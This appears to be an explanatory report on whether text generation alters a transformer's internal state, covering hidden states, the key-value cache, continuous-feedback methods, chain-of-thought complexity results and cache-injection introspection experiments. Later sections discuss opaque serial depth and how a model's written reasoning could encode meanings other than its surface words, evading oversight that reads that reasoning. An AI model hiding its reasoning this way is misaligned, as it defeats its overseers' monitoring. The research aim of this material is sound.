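# Does generating text change a language model's internal state?

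## What is a language model's internal state?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. To write, it picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation. In computing the probabilities, the network produces a very large number of vectors (lists of numbers). People who speak of a model's "internal state" usually mean some of these vectors, either those for the latest piece of text or everything the network has computed so far, but some people mean the trained network itself. Writing affects each of these differently.

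Almost all language models are transformers, mostly of the "decoder-only" kind, which process text from left to right. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) shows the design as a row of columns, one for each piece of text. Each column is a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. A forward pass is one run of the network over its input.

### One prompt, step by step

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which its model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. These pieces don't always correspond to units of meaning. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, and *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues) gives the example of "northeastern" split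 into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". For simplicity, we will assume that each word of the Colosseum prompt is one token, which gives seven positions.

Each token selects its own row in a large table, the embedding matrix, and that row is the vector with which its column starts. The vectors of the original transformer had 512 entries; 4,096 is an ordinary size today. At this stage a word like "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. (Word order comes in separately. Some models add a code for the position to the embedding, and many newer ones apply a rotation that depends on the position inside the attention step described below.)

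Each block then updates these vectors using two main parts, attention and a small feedforward network. Each part adds its output to the vector already in the column instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state, so a model with 32 layers has 32 hidden states for the word "city" alone. Usage varies. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) uses "hidden state" only for the output of a complete block and "activation" for any intermediate result, while Lincroft and colleagues call the vector at a layer and position an activation.

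Attention is the part that moves information between positions. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ it computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V$$

It then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions $j \le i$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

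$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. If the query at "of" has a large dot product with the key at "Colosseum", the value vector from "Colosseum" makes up a large share of the sum, and information about the building reaches the column for "of". A block runs several such heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer), each with its own matrices, and a further matrix combines their results. The feedforward network then processes each position separately. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a survey for philosophers, likens each column's stream to an addressable memory that the attention heads read from and write to.

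The condition $j \le i$ in the formula is the causal mask. It lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. Most of what this report says below about states and their changes follows from this restriction.

At the top of each column, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final hidden state into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The prediction from the column for "The" isn't needed, since the prompt already contains the next word. Only the prediction from the column for "of", the last token in the prompt, is used to continue the text. That column is also the only one with access to the entire input, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives as the reason to look there for any computation that depends on the whole prompt.

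The last step is to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.9 is chosen about nine times in ten. Apart from small rounding effects in the hardware, this draw is the only source of randomness, and the network computes the same vectors whenever it is given the same tokens. The chosen token carries far less information than the hidden state behind it. Liu estimates that a single token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, while the hidden state consists of thousands of numbers.

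### Three things "state" can mean

The weights are the numbers that training has set: the embedding matrix, the attention matrices, the feedforward networks, the unembedding matrix. Generation leaves them alone. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the operations of a standard layer one after another, and every one of them combines hidden states with frozen parameters. No step alters a weight. After a novel's worth of output the model has exactly the weights it had before the first word, and whatever it appears to have picked up during a conversation must sit somewhere else. (A developer may later train on saved conversations, but that is a separate process and produces a different set of weights.)

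A second meaning is the hidden state at the newest position, which is usually what people have in mind when they say the state "shifts". Suppose the sampled token is "Rome". The text now has eight tokens, so the next forward pass computes an eighth column. That column starts from the embedding of "Rome" and goes up through the layers, attending to the seven columns before it. The vector at "of" stays as it was, and the vector at "Rome" exists alongside it. Transformers don't overwrite a running vector at each word as older recurrent networks did, though it is easy to assume they do.

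When a researcher reports that the hidden state changed during an answer, they are comparing vectors at different token positions. These vectors would differ anyway because the tokens differ. For example, "city" and "of" start from different embeddings before the model has computed anything. A change is therefore interesting only if it appears on some fixed measure, such as how much information the vectors contain about the correct answer to a problem.

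"State" can also mean the whole collection of positions, which grows with each step. To build the column for "Rome", attention needs the keys and values of the seven earlier positions at every layer. Recomputing them would give the same results, so the software stores them in the key-value cache and adds one new key and one new value per attention head and layer at each step. Raschka's *Coding the KV Cache in LLMs* shows that in the text "Time flies fast", the keys and values for "Time" and "flies" stay the same when "fast" is added.

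The vectors at "city" are identical because "Rome" comes later and cannot affect them. The starting vector depends on the token "city" and on nothing later. The first block adds information from positions one to six, none of which depends on anything later, and the same is true of every later block. Hugging Face's *Caching*, a page from the documentation of a widely used software library, states that a token's representation "never changes with respect to future tokens" once the model has processed it.

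Jurafsky and Martin discuss the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", which can continue with "was too tired" (the chicken) or "was too wide" (the road). When the model processes "it", neither ending is there yet, and the vector at that position may carry aspects of both animal and road. A human reader who reaches "wide" goes back, in a sense, and settles what "it" meant, but a transformer never updates the vector at "it". If the model works out the reference, it does so in the columns for "wide" and later tokens, which can attend to "it", "chicken" and "road" together.

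The cache fills in two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. During decoding, it processes one generated token at a time. The cache gets large quickly. For Gemma 3-4B-IT, a small open model, Qasim and colleagues count 4 heads in each of 34 layers, with each head storing a key and a value of 256 two-byte numbers each, or about 136 kilobytes per token.

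Some models have sliding-window layers (29 of the 34 layers in that same Gemma model), which are an exception to the steady growth. These layers attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so the software can discard entries as they fall out of range, but later text still does not revise what those entries contained. Keys and values are hidden states multiplied by frozen matrices, plus the rotation for position, so it makes little difference to the argument whether the collection is described as stored keys and values or as all the hidden states so far. Whether that collection holds anything beyond what the text determines is a separate question.

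### Before the word or after it

The model computes the hidden state at "of" from input that includes "of", and it uses the hidden states at that position to predict "Rome". Researchers can therefore label this vector as belonging to either "of" or "Rome", and papers use both labels.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, file it under the token read. They write $\mathbf{a}(x_{\le j})$ for the state at token $j$, computed from the tokens up to and including $j$. Their subject is the word "wait" in the output of reasoning models, which write out a long working before they answer, and since they want to know what leads up to the word, they cut each text immediately before "wait" and examine the last state that remains. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, work on similar material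 with the opposite convention. Their representation of the $t$-th generated token is

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathcal{A}\big(\mathcal{M}(x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}_{<t}$ the generated tokens before number $t$, $\mathcal{M}$ the model and $\mathcal{A}$ the operation that extracts the vector. Token $t$ is missing from the input. What they call the representation of "Wait" is thus the vector from which the model predicted "Wait", and Troitskii and colleagues would assign that vector to the token in front.

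Software makes this confusion easy. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the hidden states that its generation routine returns as "one element for each generated token". The first element comes from the pass over the prompt, before any token has been generated, and generation ends without feeding the last token back into the model. Each element therefore belongs to the pass that produced the token, so anyone using the list follows the convention of Qian and colleagues, perhaps without noticing. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) uses states "at generated-token positions", numbered from 1 to $T$, which fits either convention.

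An offset of one position in how states are labelled determines what a result can mean. Suppose a study finds a sudden jump in the state labelled "Wait". If the label refers to the predicted token, the jump came before the word, so the word cannot have caused it. If the label refers to the token read, "Wait" was already in the input, and the jump may be an effect of the word or may only reflect the embedding of an unusual token.

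### Tools for reading and altering hidden states

A hidden state is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers, and researchers have a few standard methods for finding out what information it contains. Some methods only read the numbers, while others change them and observe the effect on the model's output.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether a statement is true. Feucht and colleagues use linear probes to recover which tokens are near a given position. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Lecture slides for CS221M illustrate this with a classifier that predicts who will pass the final exam from the number of assignments each student handed in. Its predictions don't tell the professor what would help anyone pass.

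The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and sends it straight through the model's own output step, as if the remaining layers did not exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as applying the final transformation to an intermediate state $h_\ell$ in place of the last one, $h_L$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\, W_U\big)$$

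where LN is a normalisation that rescales the vector. The technique goes back to a 2020 blog post by a writer called nostalgebraist. The tuned lens, a refinement that *What do your logits know?* (2026) also describes, first passes the state through a learned correction for each layer, because middle layers do not quite share the format of the last. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower reads, at layer 20, as "France" in first place and "Paris" in third. They warn against taking such readings as what the model is about to write: later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model relies on may never surface as a top-ranked token.

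A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to hidden states to push the model towards a concept or behaviour. Researchers often compute one by averaging the hidden states for each of two sets of texts, such as English and Spanish sentences, and subtracting one average from the other. Troitskii and colleagues add their vectors at the last token of the input and at every generated position after it. They scale each vector to the size of the hidden state it is added to, because too strong a push reduces the output to repetition.

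Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. It takes three forward passes. First, the researcher runs a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its hidden states. Second, the researcher runs a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", to confirm that the model continues with "Rome". Third, the researcher runs the target prompt again, but replaces the vector at one layer and position with its counterpart from the source run. If the model now continues with "Paris", that vector alone held the information that distinguishes the two prompts. If it still continues with "Rome", that information is at another layer or position, and the researcher tests the next one.

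## How does a generated token enter later computation?

In a standard transformer, the only new input to each forward pass is the identity of one token. The weights are fixed and the cache already exists, so any effect of generating that token on later computation must start from its row of the embedding matrix.

### One step in order

Suppose the text has $t-1$ tokens and the model has just computed the probabilities for the next one. The software draws a token $y_t$ and looks up its embedding:

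$$h_t^{(0)} = E[y_t]$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ stands for the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer first rescales the vector it receives to a standard size, which gives $\bar h_t$, and then computes a query, a key and a value. In the form that Qasim and colleagues give for current models, these are

$$q_t = \mathrm{rot}_t(\bar h_t W^Q), \qquad k_t = \mathrm{rot}_t(\bar h_t W^K), \qquad v_t = \bar h_t W^V$$

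where $\mathrm{rot}_t$ turns a vector by angles proportional to the position $t$. Since the query and the key both get this treatment, their dot product depends on how far apart the two positions are, and a stored key stays usable however long the text becomes.

The software appends $k_t$ and $v_t$ to this layer's cache, which now holds $t$ keys and $t$ values. The softmax from the previous section gives position $j$ a weight $\alpha_{tj}$ proportional to $\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$, and the output is the weighted sum $a_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j$.

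Each of the layer's $H$ heads produces its own $a_t$. A matrix $W^O$ combines them, the layer adds the result to the hidden state, and the feedforward network (FF) makes a second addition:

$$\hat h_t = h_t^{(\ell)} + [a_t^{(1)};\dots;a_t^{(H)}]\,W^O, \qquad h_t^{(\ell+1)} = \hat h_t + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{norm}(\hat h_t))$$

The next layer does the same with its own matrices and stored keys and values. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final state into probabilities for token $t+1$, and the process repeats. The model can discard the queries because no later position uses them.

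A new token does not change the columns at earlier positions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) defines the attention weights at position $i$ as a softmax over the scores for positions 1 to $i$, followed by zeros for all later positions. The new token therefore has a weight of exactly zero in every earlier position's attention sum, at every layer. Without this causal mask, the new key would add a term to the denominator of every earlier softmax, and the software would have to recompute the whole text after each token.

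### A word with no content of its own

Suppose a prompt says when and where a bridge was built, and the model has written "The bridge has stood". The next word could be "since" or "near". Neither word contains the date or the location, but the choice can determine which of these facts the model uses in its next computation.

A toy version with one attention head has two stored positions. The first carries the date, with value $(1,0)$, and the second carries the location, with value $(0,1)$. The new token's own value is $(0,0)$, so it adds nothing to the output. The query for "since" matches the first position's key, and the query for "near" matches the second's. The matching score is $\ln 4$ (about 1.39) after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and all other scores are 0. For either word, the exponentials are 4, 1 and 1 in some order, which sum to 6.

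| New token | Scores (date, location, itself) | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "since" | $\ln 4,\ 0,\ 0$ | $4/6,\ 1/6,\ 1/6$ | $(0.67,\ 0.17)$ |
| "near" | $0,\ \ln 4,\ 0$ | $1/6,\ 4/6,\ 1/6$ | $(0.17,\ 0.67)$ |

The stored values are identical in both rows. Only the query differs, and it turns a mostly-date output into a mostly-location one.

The effect also lasts beyond this step. The new token's value at this layer stays $(0,0)$, but the layer adds its output to the hidden state, and the next layer computes its key and value from that sum. If the next layer's value matrix passes these two coordinates through unchanged (and we ignore the rescaling), that layer's cache now holds $(0.67, 0.17)$ at the position of "since". Later tokens can get the date from there as well as from the prompt.

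In a long text, a key with a score of $\ln 4$ gets little weight: 4/1004, or 0.4%, against 1,000 other positions with score 0. To get two thirds of the weight against $n$ such positions, a key needs a score of $\ln 2n$, which is about 7.6 for $n = 1000$. A short function word can therefore redirect attention over a long prompt only if training has given it a query that fits a few keys very closely. The architecture allows this, but we can't tell from the arithmetic which words do it in a trained model.

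### What sampling discards

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most about 17 bits ($\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$), and most tokens carry much less. For example, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 conveys about 0.15 bits. A hidden state in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 coordinates of two bytes each, or 40,960 bits, which is roughly 2,400 times the 17-bit limit. This ratio overstates how much is lost, because it compares against storage size and tiny differences in a coordinate may have no effect, but a token still conveys very little of the information in a hidden state.

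*Stream of Belief* (Yao, Dong and Du, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question where the model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 and 0 to answers A, B, C and D. Greedy decoding picks A. The next pass starts from the embedding of "A", the same vector it would have received if the model had been 99% sure of A.

*CoTS* (2026), which proposes a remedy, describes sampling as discarding the alternatives immediately. This is right about the embedding and too strong about the model as a whole. The position at which the model weighed A against B is still in the cache, and later tokens can attend to it. What they can't do is use all of it at any depth. As Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, point out, a layer can read earlier positions only as the layers beneath it left them. The past states within reach of layer $\ell$ at position $t$ are

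$$\{(t', \ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

Suppose layer 30 of a 34-layer model ranks A first and B second. When the model processes the next token, layers 31 to 34 can read that result from the cache, but layers 1 to 30 cannot. The top layer's output never enters the cache. Only the sampled token passes from the top layer at one position to the bottom layer at the next.

### Feeding back more than one token

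Several methods of 2026 try to widen this passage. The simplest ones leave the trained model alone and change only what goes back in. They build on Soft Thinking, a method from 2025 that replaces the embedding of the drawn token with an average of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$z_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,E[v]$$

In the multiple-choice example, the next input would be $0.55\,E[A] + 0.30\,E[B] + 0.15\,E[C]$. Yao and colleagues let four copies of a model exchange blocks of 384 such vectors. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) draws several tokens independently and merges them. The result is an ordinary token when the model is confident and all the draws agree. *CoTS* mixes the average with the embedding of the drawn token, because a frozen model that receives only averages tends to drift into unstable or repetitive text.

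An ordinary model probably makes little use of the mixture. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, ran Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and at every fiftieth step also ran a second pass with the mixture replaced by its most probable token. The hidden states from the two passes pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 out of a maximum of 1. They conclude that the model reduces the mixture to a single interpretation within the first few layers, and they suggest that pretraining biases it towards committing to one token. But the weights in the mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96-to-4 split between two tokens. At most steps one token had nearly all the weight, so the experiment is weak evidence about what the model would do with an even mixture.

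The benchmark results are also hard to reconcile. Yao and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B with Soft Thinking scores 62.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. *TYLER* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.4% for the same method, model and problems, compared with 82.6% for ordinary written working. Differences in set-up must account for most of the gap between the two Soft Thinking scores, and neither score shows a gain from mixing.

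Other methods feed back a hidden state and train the model to use it. Coconut, from 2024, uses the final hidden state directly as the next input, in what are called continuous steps. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 this way on a logic puzzle, it scored 99.0% both with the continuous steps and after they were removed. The model had learned to get the answer from the question in one pass. A two-layer model that they trained from scratch with continuous steps fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them. Whether a model relies on the fed-back state therefore seems to depend on how it was trained, not only on whether the state is available.

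The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the drawn token and combines it with the previous top-layer state $h_{t-1}$:

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the token controls how much each entry of the hidden state is scaled down. Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models mostly in the standard way and introduced the feedback late in training. After instruction tuning, switching the feedback on in one of these models raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 67.9% to 71.0%, but lowered its score on MATH-500 from 46.0% to 45.4%. Other training runs gained on both, so the benefit looks real but modest.

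The top layer may not be the best source of feedback. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed back the state after each block in turn and got the lowest prediction error from block 7 of 8 in one model and block 8 of 10 in another. They suggest that the final state is specialised for predicting the next token, and the next position receives that token anyway. If so, the bit-counting above overstates the loss, because some of what sampling discards is a more elaborate version of what it keeps. The paper's design lets each layer read the previous position's outputs from the same layer and every layer above it. Average accuracy over seventeen benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0% for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

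### Why feedback adds computing power

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. To find a ball hidden under one of five cups after a long list of shuffles, one has to apply the shuffles in order. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on, takes fewer rounds than applying them one at a time, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays the same.

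Writing out intermediate results gets around the limit. If the model writes down where the ball is after each shuffle, each pass only has to read the last written position, look up the next shuffle, apply it and write the result. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A result that took all the layers to compute becomes an input to the first layer, so the next pass can use every layer to continue from it. The result has to fit into tokens for this to work.

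In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate an upper limit on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that does not pass through a readable token. At the maximum text length, the limit is 4,490 operations for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for the 27B model. Text length accounts for only 120 of the 1B model's 4,490 operations. Any calculation that needs a chain longer than its model's limit must go through written text at some point.

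Continuous feedback increases the number of layers that can run in sequence without passing through a token, but not the total number. With or without it, a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can run a chain of about $T \times L$ layers, as Wang and colleagues note. In a standard transformer, a token interrupts that chain after every $L$ layers, whereas a full-bandwidth transformer has a second, uninterrupted path alongside the tokens. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that developers should report this uninterrupted depth, because people who oversee a model by reading its written reasoning depend on the interruptions. They also don't count a sum of several token embeddings as readable, since such sums never appear in a model's original training. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation graphs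 of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Two papers prove formal versions of the argument about layers. Both study which problems a transformer can solve using chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, when the number of written tokens may grow with the input length $n$.

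Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens. They prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side means that some transformer can do with $t(n)$ tokens whatever a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in $t(n)$ steps. The right side limits the transformer to what a machine with about $t(n)$ cells of memory can do. A second upper bound limits it to what a machine can do in roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps.

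The proof of the left side is a construction. Each generated token records one step of the machine: the state it entered, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. For the next step, attention adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position on its tape, then retrieves the most recent token that records a write at that position. The feedforward network looks up the machine's rule, and the model writes the next record. The model reconstructs the part of the tape it needs from the text at each step, because no single token contains the whole tape.

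Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. For a circuit with $T$ gates, the transformer writes on the order of $T$ tokens, each of which is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's inputs from the prompt or from earlier tokens, and the feedforward network computes the result.

| Written tokens | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
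|---|---|---|
| None | inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ (an earlier result) | inside $\mathsf{AC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | inside $\mathsf{L}$ | inside $\mathsf{AC}^0$ |
| About $n$ | all regular languages | all regular languages |
| Polynomial in $n$ | exactly $\mathsf{P}$ | exactly $\mathsf{P/poly}$ |

$\mathsf{AC}^0$ is the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take any number of inputs. Such circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ also allows gates that take a majority vote. $\mathsf{L}$ contains the problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and $\mathsf{P}$ contains those solvable in polynomial time. Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. $\mathsf{P/poly}$ is like $\mathsf{P}$ but allows a separate circuit for each input length. A few extra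 tokens therefore add little computational power, while a number proportional to the input length is enough to track the cups.

Merrill and Sabharwal let the numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text length. Their lower bound also assumes an idealised attention that spreads its weight equally over some positions and gives exactly zero to the rest, a mask that stops a position from attending to itself, and a normalisation step that can act on a selected part of the vector. Their upper bounds hold with or without these three assumptions.

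Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, which is closer to real hardware, and let the embedding size grow with $\log n$. But they allow different weights for each input length, and their construction writes a description of the circuit into the position codes. This is why they get $\mathsf{P/poly}$, which contains some problems that no single computer program can solve.

Showing that written tokens add power also requires an upper limit on what models can compute without them. Li and colleagues prove unconditionally that models with fixed precision can compute more with written tokens than without them. For the logarithmic precision that Merrill and Sabharwal use, the same conclusion depends on the standard but unproved assumption that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than the classes above it.

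Later work removes one of the less realistic conditions by using softmax attention, as actual models do. Softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with unlimited chain of thought can also compute anything a Turing machine can, though for arbitrary languages the proof needs relative positional encodings. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without chain of thought inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

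These lower bounds all show that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal say their results don't show that training will find such weights. Li and colleagues offer some evidence that it can. They trained small transformers on the cup problem, using long lists of permutations of five objects. Models that wrote out the running result solved the task, while models that had to answer at once stayed at about 20% accuracy, no better than guessing one of five.

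The written results might have helped only by giving the models more to learn from, so Li and colleagues also trained a third group to predict the same running results at the positions of the original input, without receiving them back as tokens. These models did not solve the task well. For the successful group, however, the researchers had written out the correct working by hand for every training example, so the experiment leaves open whether a model would discover such working on its own.

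## Does anything carry over between steps besides the text?

Each step of a standard transformer starts from the text so far and the key-value cache. Researchers agree on how both work, but they have published answers that seem to conflict about whether the cache counts as a memory separate from the text.

### The text as the only state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that the tokens carry everything. They treat the model as a function $\mathcal{M}$ that takes a sequence of tokens and returns one more. Starting from the user's input $S_0$, each step appends the output to the input:

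$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two sequences. (Sampling is random, so they count the random seed as part of the call.) Only $S_k$ enters the next call. On this account, the vectors that the network computes at one step do not persist, and the next step recreates them from the text, exactly as they were. The cache saves the work of doing so and adds no information.

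One analogy for the model is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. The person would write down partial results, though probably not every mental step behind them, and might use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

Their other example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. Each number is a sum of products of earlier ones:

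$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

A function produces the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 by repeatedly reading the numbers so far and appending the next one. It computes the last number from all five earlier ones, as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. These products never appear in the text, and a reader could not tell from the sequence which method produced it. Another function might compute two numbers per call and write only the second, which would leave 1, 5, 42.

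The written numbers may also not mean what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues describe a function that writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from its inputs, computes the next Catalan number, and adds 10 before writing the result. This works as well as writing the Catalan numbers themselves, but a reader who took the written numbers at face value would misread all of them. Levy and colleagues suggest that a model's sentence "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise encode something other than reconsidering.

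The Catalan functions are programs someone could write, so they show what a system of this kind could do but not whether language models do it. Levy and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt that they do. Training on an enormous amount of ordinary language may bias models towards using words in their ordinary sense, and an elaborate code would take extra computation.

### Deleting the cache

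If the tokens determine everything, deleting the cache should affect only the speed. Qasim and colleagues tested this on six open models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens by greedy decoding, first with the cache and then without it, which meant running the whole text through the network again at every step. Each model wrote the same 30 tokens both times, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

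In another test, the researchers ran "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?" through a small model, and at one layer replaced the second prompt's hidden states with those of the first. The model then answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as in the run on the Australian question. This happened at every layer of the two models they tried. The result is expected from the architecture, since the remaining layers have the same weights and receive the same input, but it confirms that nothing else in the software influences the answer.

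The researchers found an exception in the sliding-window layers of Gemma 3-4B, which attend only to recent tokens. When they rebuilt keys and values from saved hidden states instead of from the text, the results for ordinary layers matched the cached ones bit for bit. In the sliding-window layers, the values matched but the keys did not, because the software rotates those keys according to their position in the window and the reconstruction used their position in the whole text. Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test with four answer options, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the level of guessing. But the same model passed the 30-token test, where the software processed the text from scratch. The reconstruction lacked the correct position numbers, so its failure is not evidence that the model carries hidden information between steps.

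Rounding is a more general complication, because computers store these numbers with limited precision and the order of additions can change the result. In FP16, a common 16-bit format, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048. Adding 1 to 2048 twice therefore gives 2048, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 2048 gives 2050. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that runs with and without the cache add numbers in different orders and, in FP16, end up producing different tokens. Qasim and colleagues used another 16-bit format and generated only 30 tokens, which may be why they saw no difference.

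The text and weights determine the cache only up to rounding differences. These differences are the same every time for a given input, model and machine, and there is no sign that they record anything about the conversation.

### Past computation that later steps can read

*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a blog post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues about their own experiments, takes the opposite position. "Transformers are stateful within a conversation!" they write, calling the contrary belief a common misconception. They grant that a provider could recompute the cache instead of storing it, with the same effect on the next token. They argue that later steps can read the results of earlier computation, and that these results can matter even if they never appear in the text.

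The architecture offers many routes for this. Take a result at one position and layer, and a later computation $m$ positions to the right and $n$ layers higher. The information can cover the $m$ positions in one jump or spread them over attention steps at several layers, which gives

$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

routes. For two positions and one layer there are three. For 30 positions and 30 layers there are about $10^{17}$. This establishes that earlier computation is within reach, subject to the limit from the last section that a layer can read only what the layers beneath it produced. It doesn't establish that a trained model uses any particular route, and however many routes there are, they all start from vectors that the text fixes.

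*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog post, tested whether a model uses information that is in the cache but not in the text. It adapted a method from earlier work at Anthropic, in which Claude models detected concepts injected into their hidden states about 20% of the time.

They mainly tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. For each of nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music), they made a steering vector by contrasting prompts such as "Please talk about cats" with "Please talk about anything". They wrote the user's first message and the model's reply in advance, and added the steering vector to the hidden states in layers 21 to 42 while the software built the cache for those messages. Then they stopped adding the vector and asked whether the model detected an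 injected thought. They began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

The conversation's text is the same with and without the injection, and the vector is no longer being added when the question is asked. Any difference in the answer must therefore come through the cached keys and values.

When the prompt contained only an accurate description of the procedure, injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without it and 0.3% with it. The researchers then added a document that explains how information flows through the cache and includes the abstract of the Anthropic paper. With that document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without injection and 39.9% with it, averaged over the nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. "No" was still the more likely answer on average.

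They tried 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of document (including none). They scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, the average of the "yes" rate with injection and the "no" rate without it, so guessing scores 50%. The scores varied widely, and the pattern is hard to explain. The best score, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, combined with a page of meaningless Latin filler. With the introspection document, a false description, that the researchers had fine-tuned the weights, scored 84%, while the true description scored 70%. A poetic document about salience raised the "yes" rate to 47% without injection, and injection lowered it.

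Much of the signal also disappears before the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens and found that the difference between injected and clean runs appears around layer 48 and peaks around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approaches 100% under injection. The difference then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the model to deny such things, but they did not test this.

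### Is it only a bias towards "yes"?

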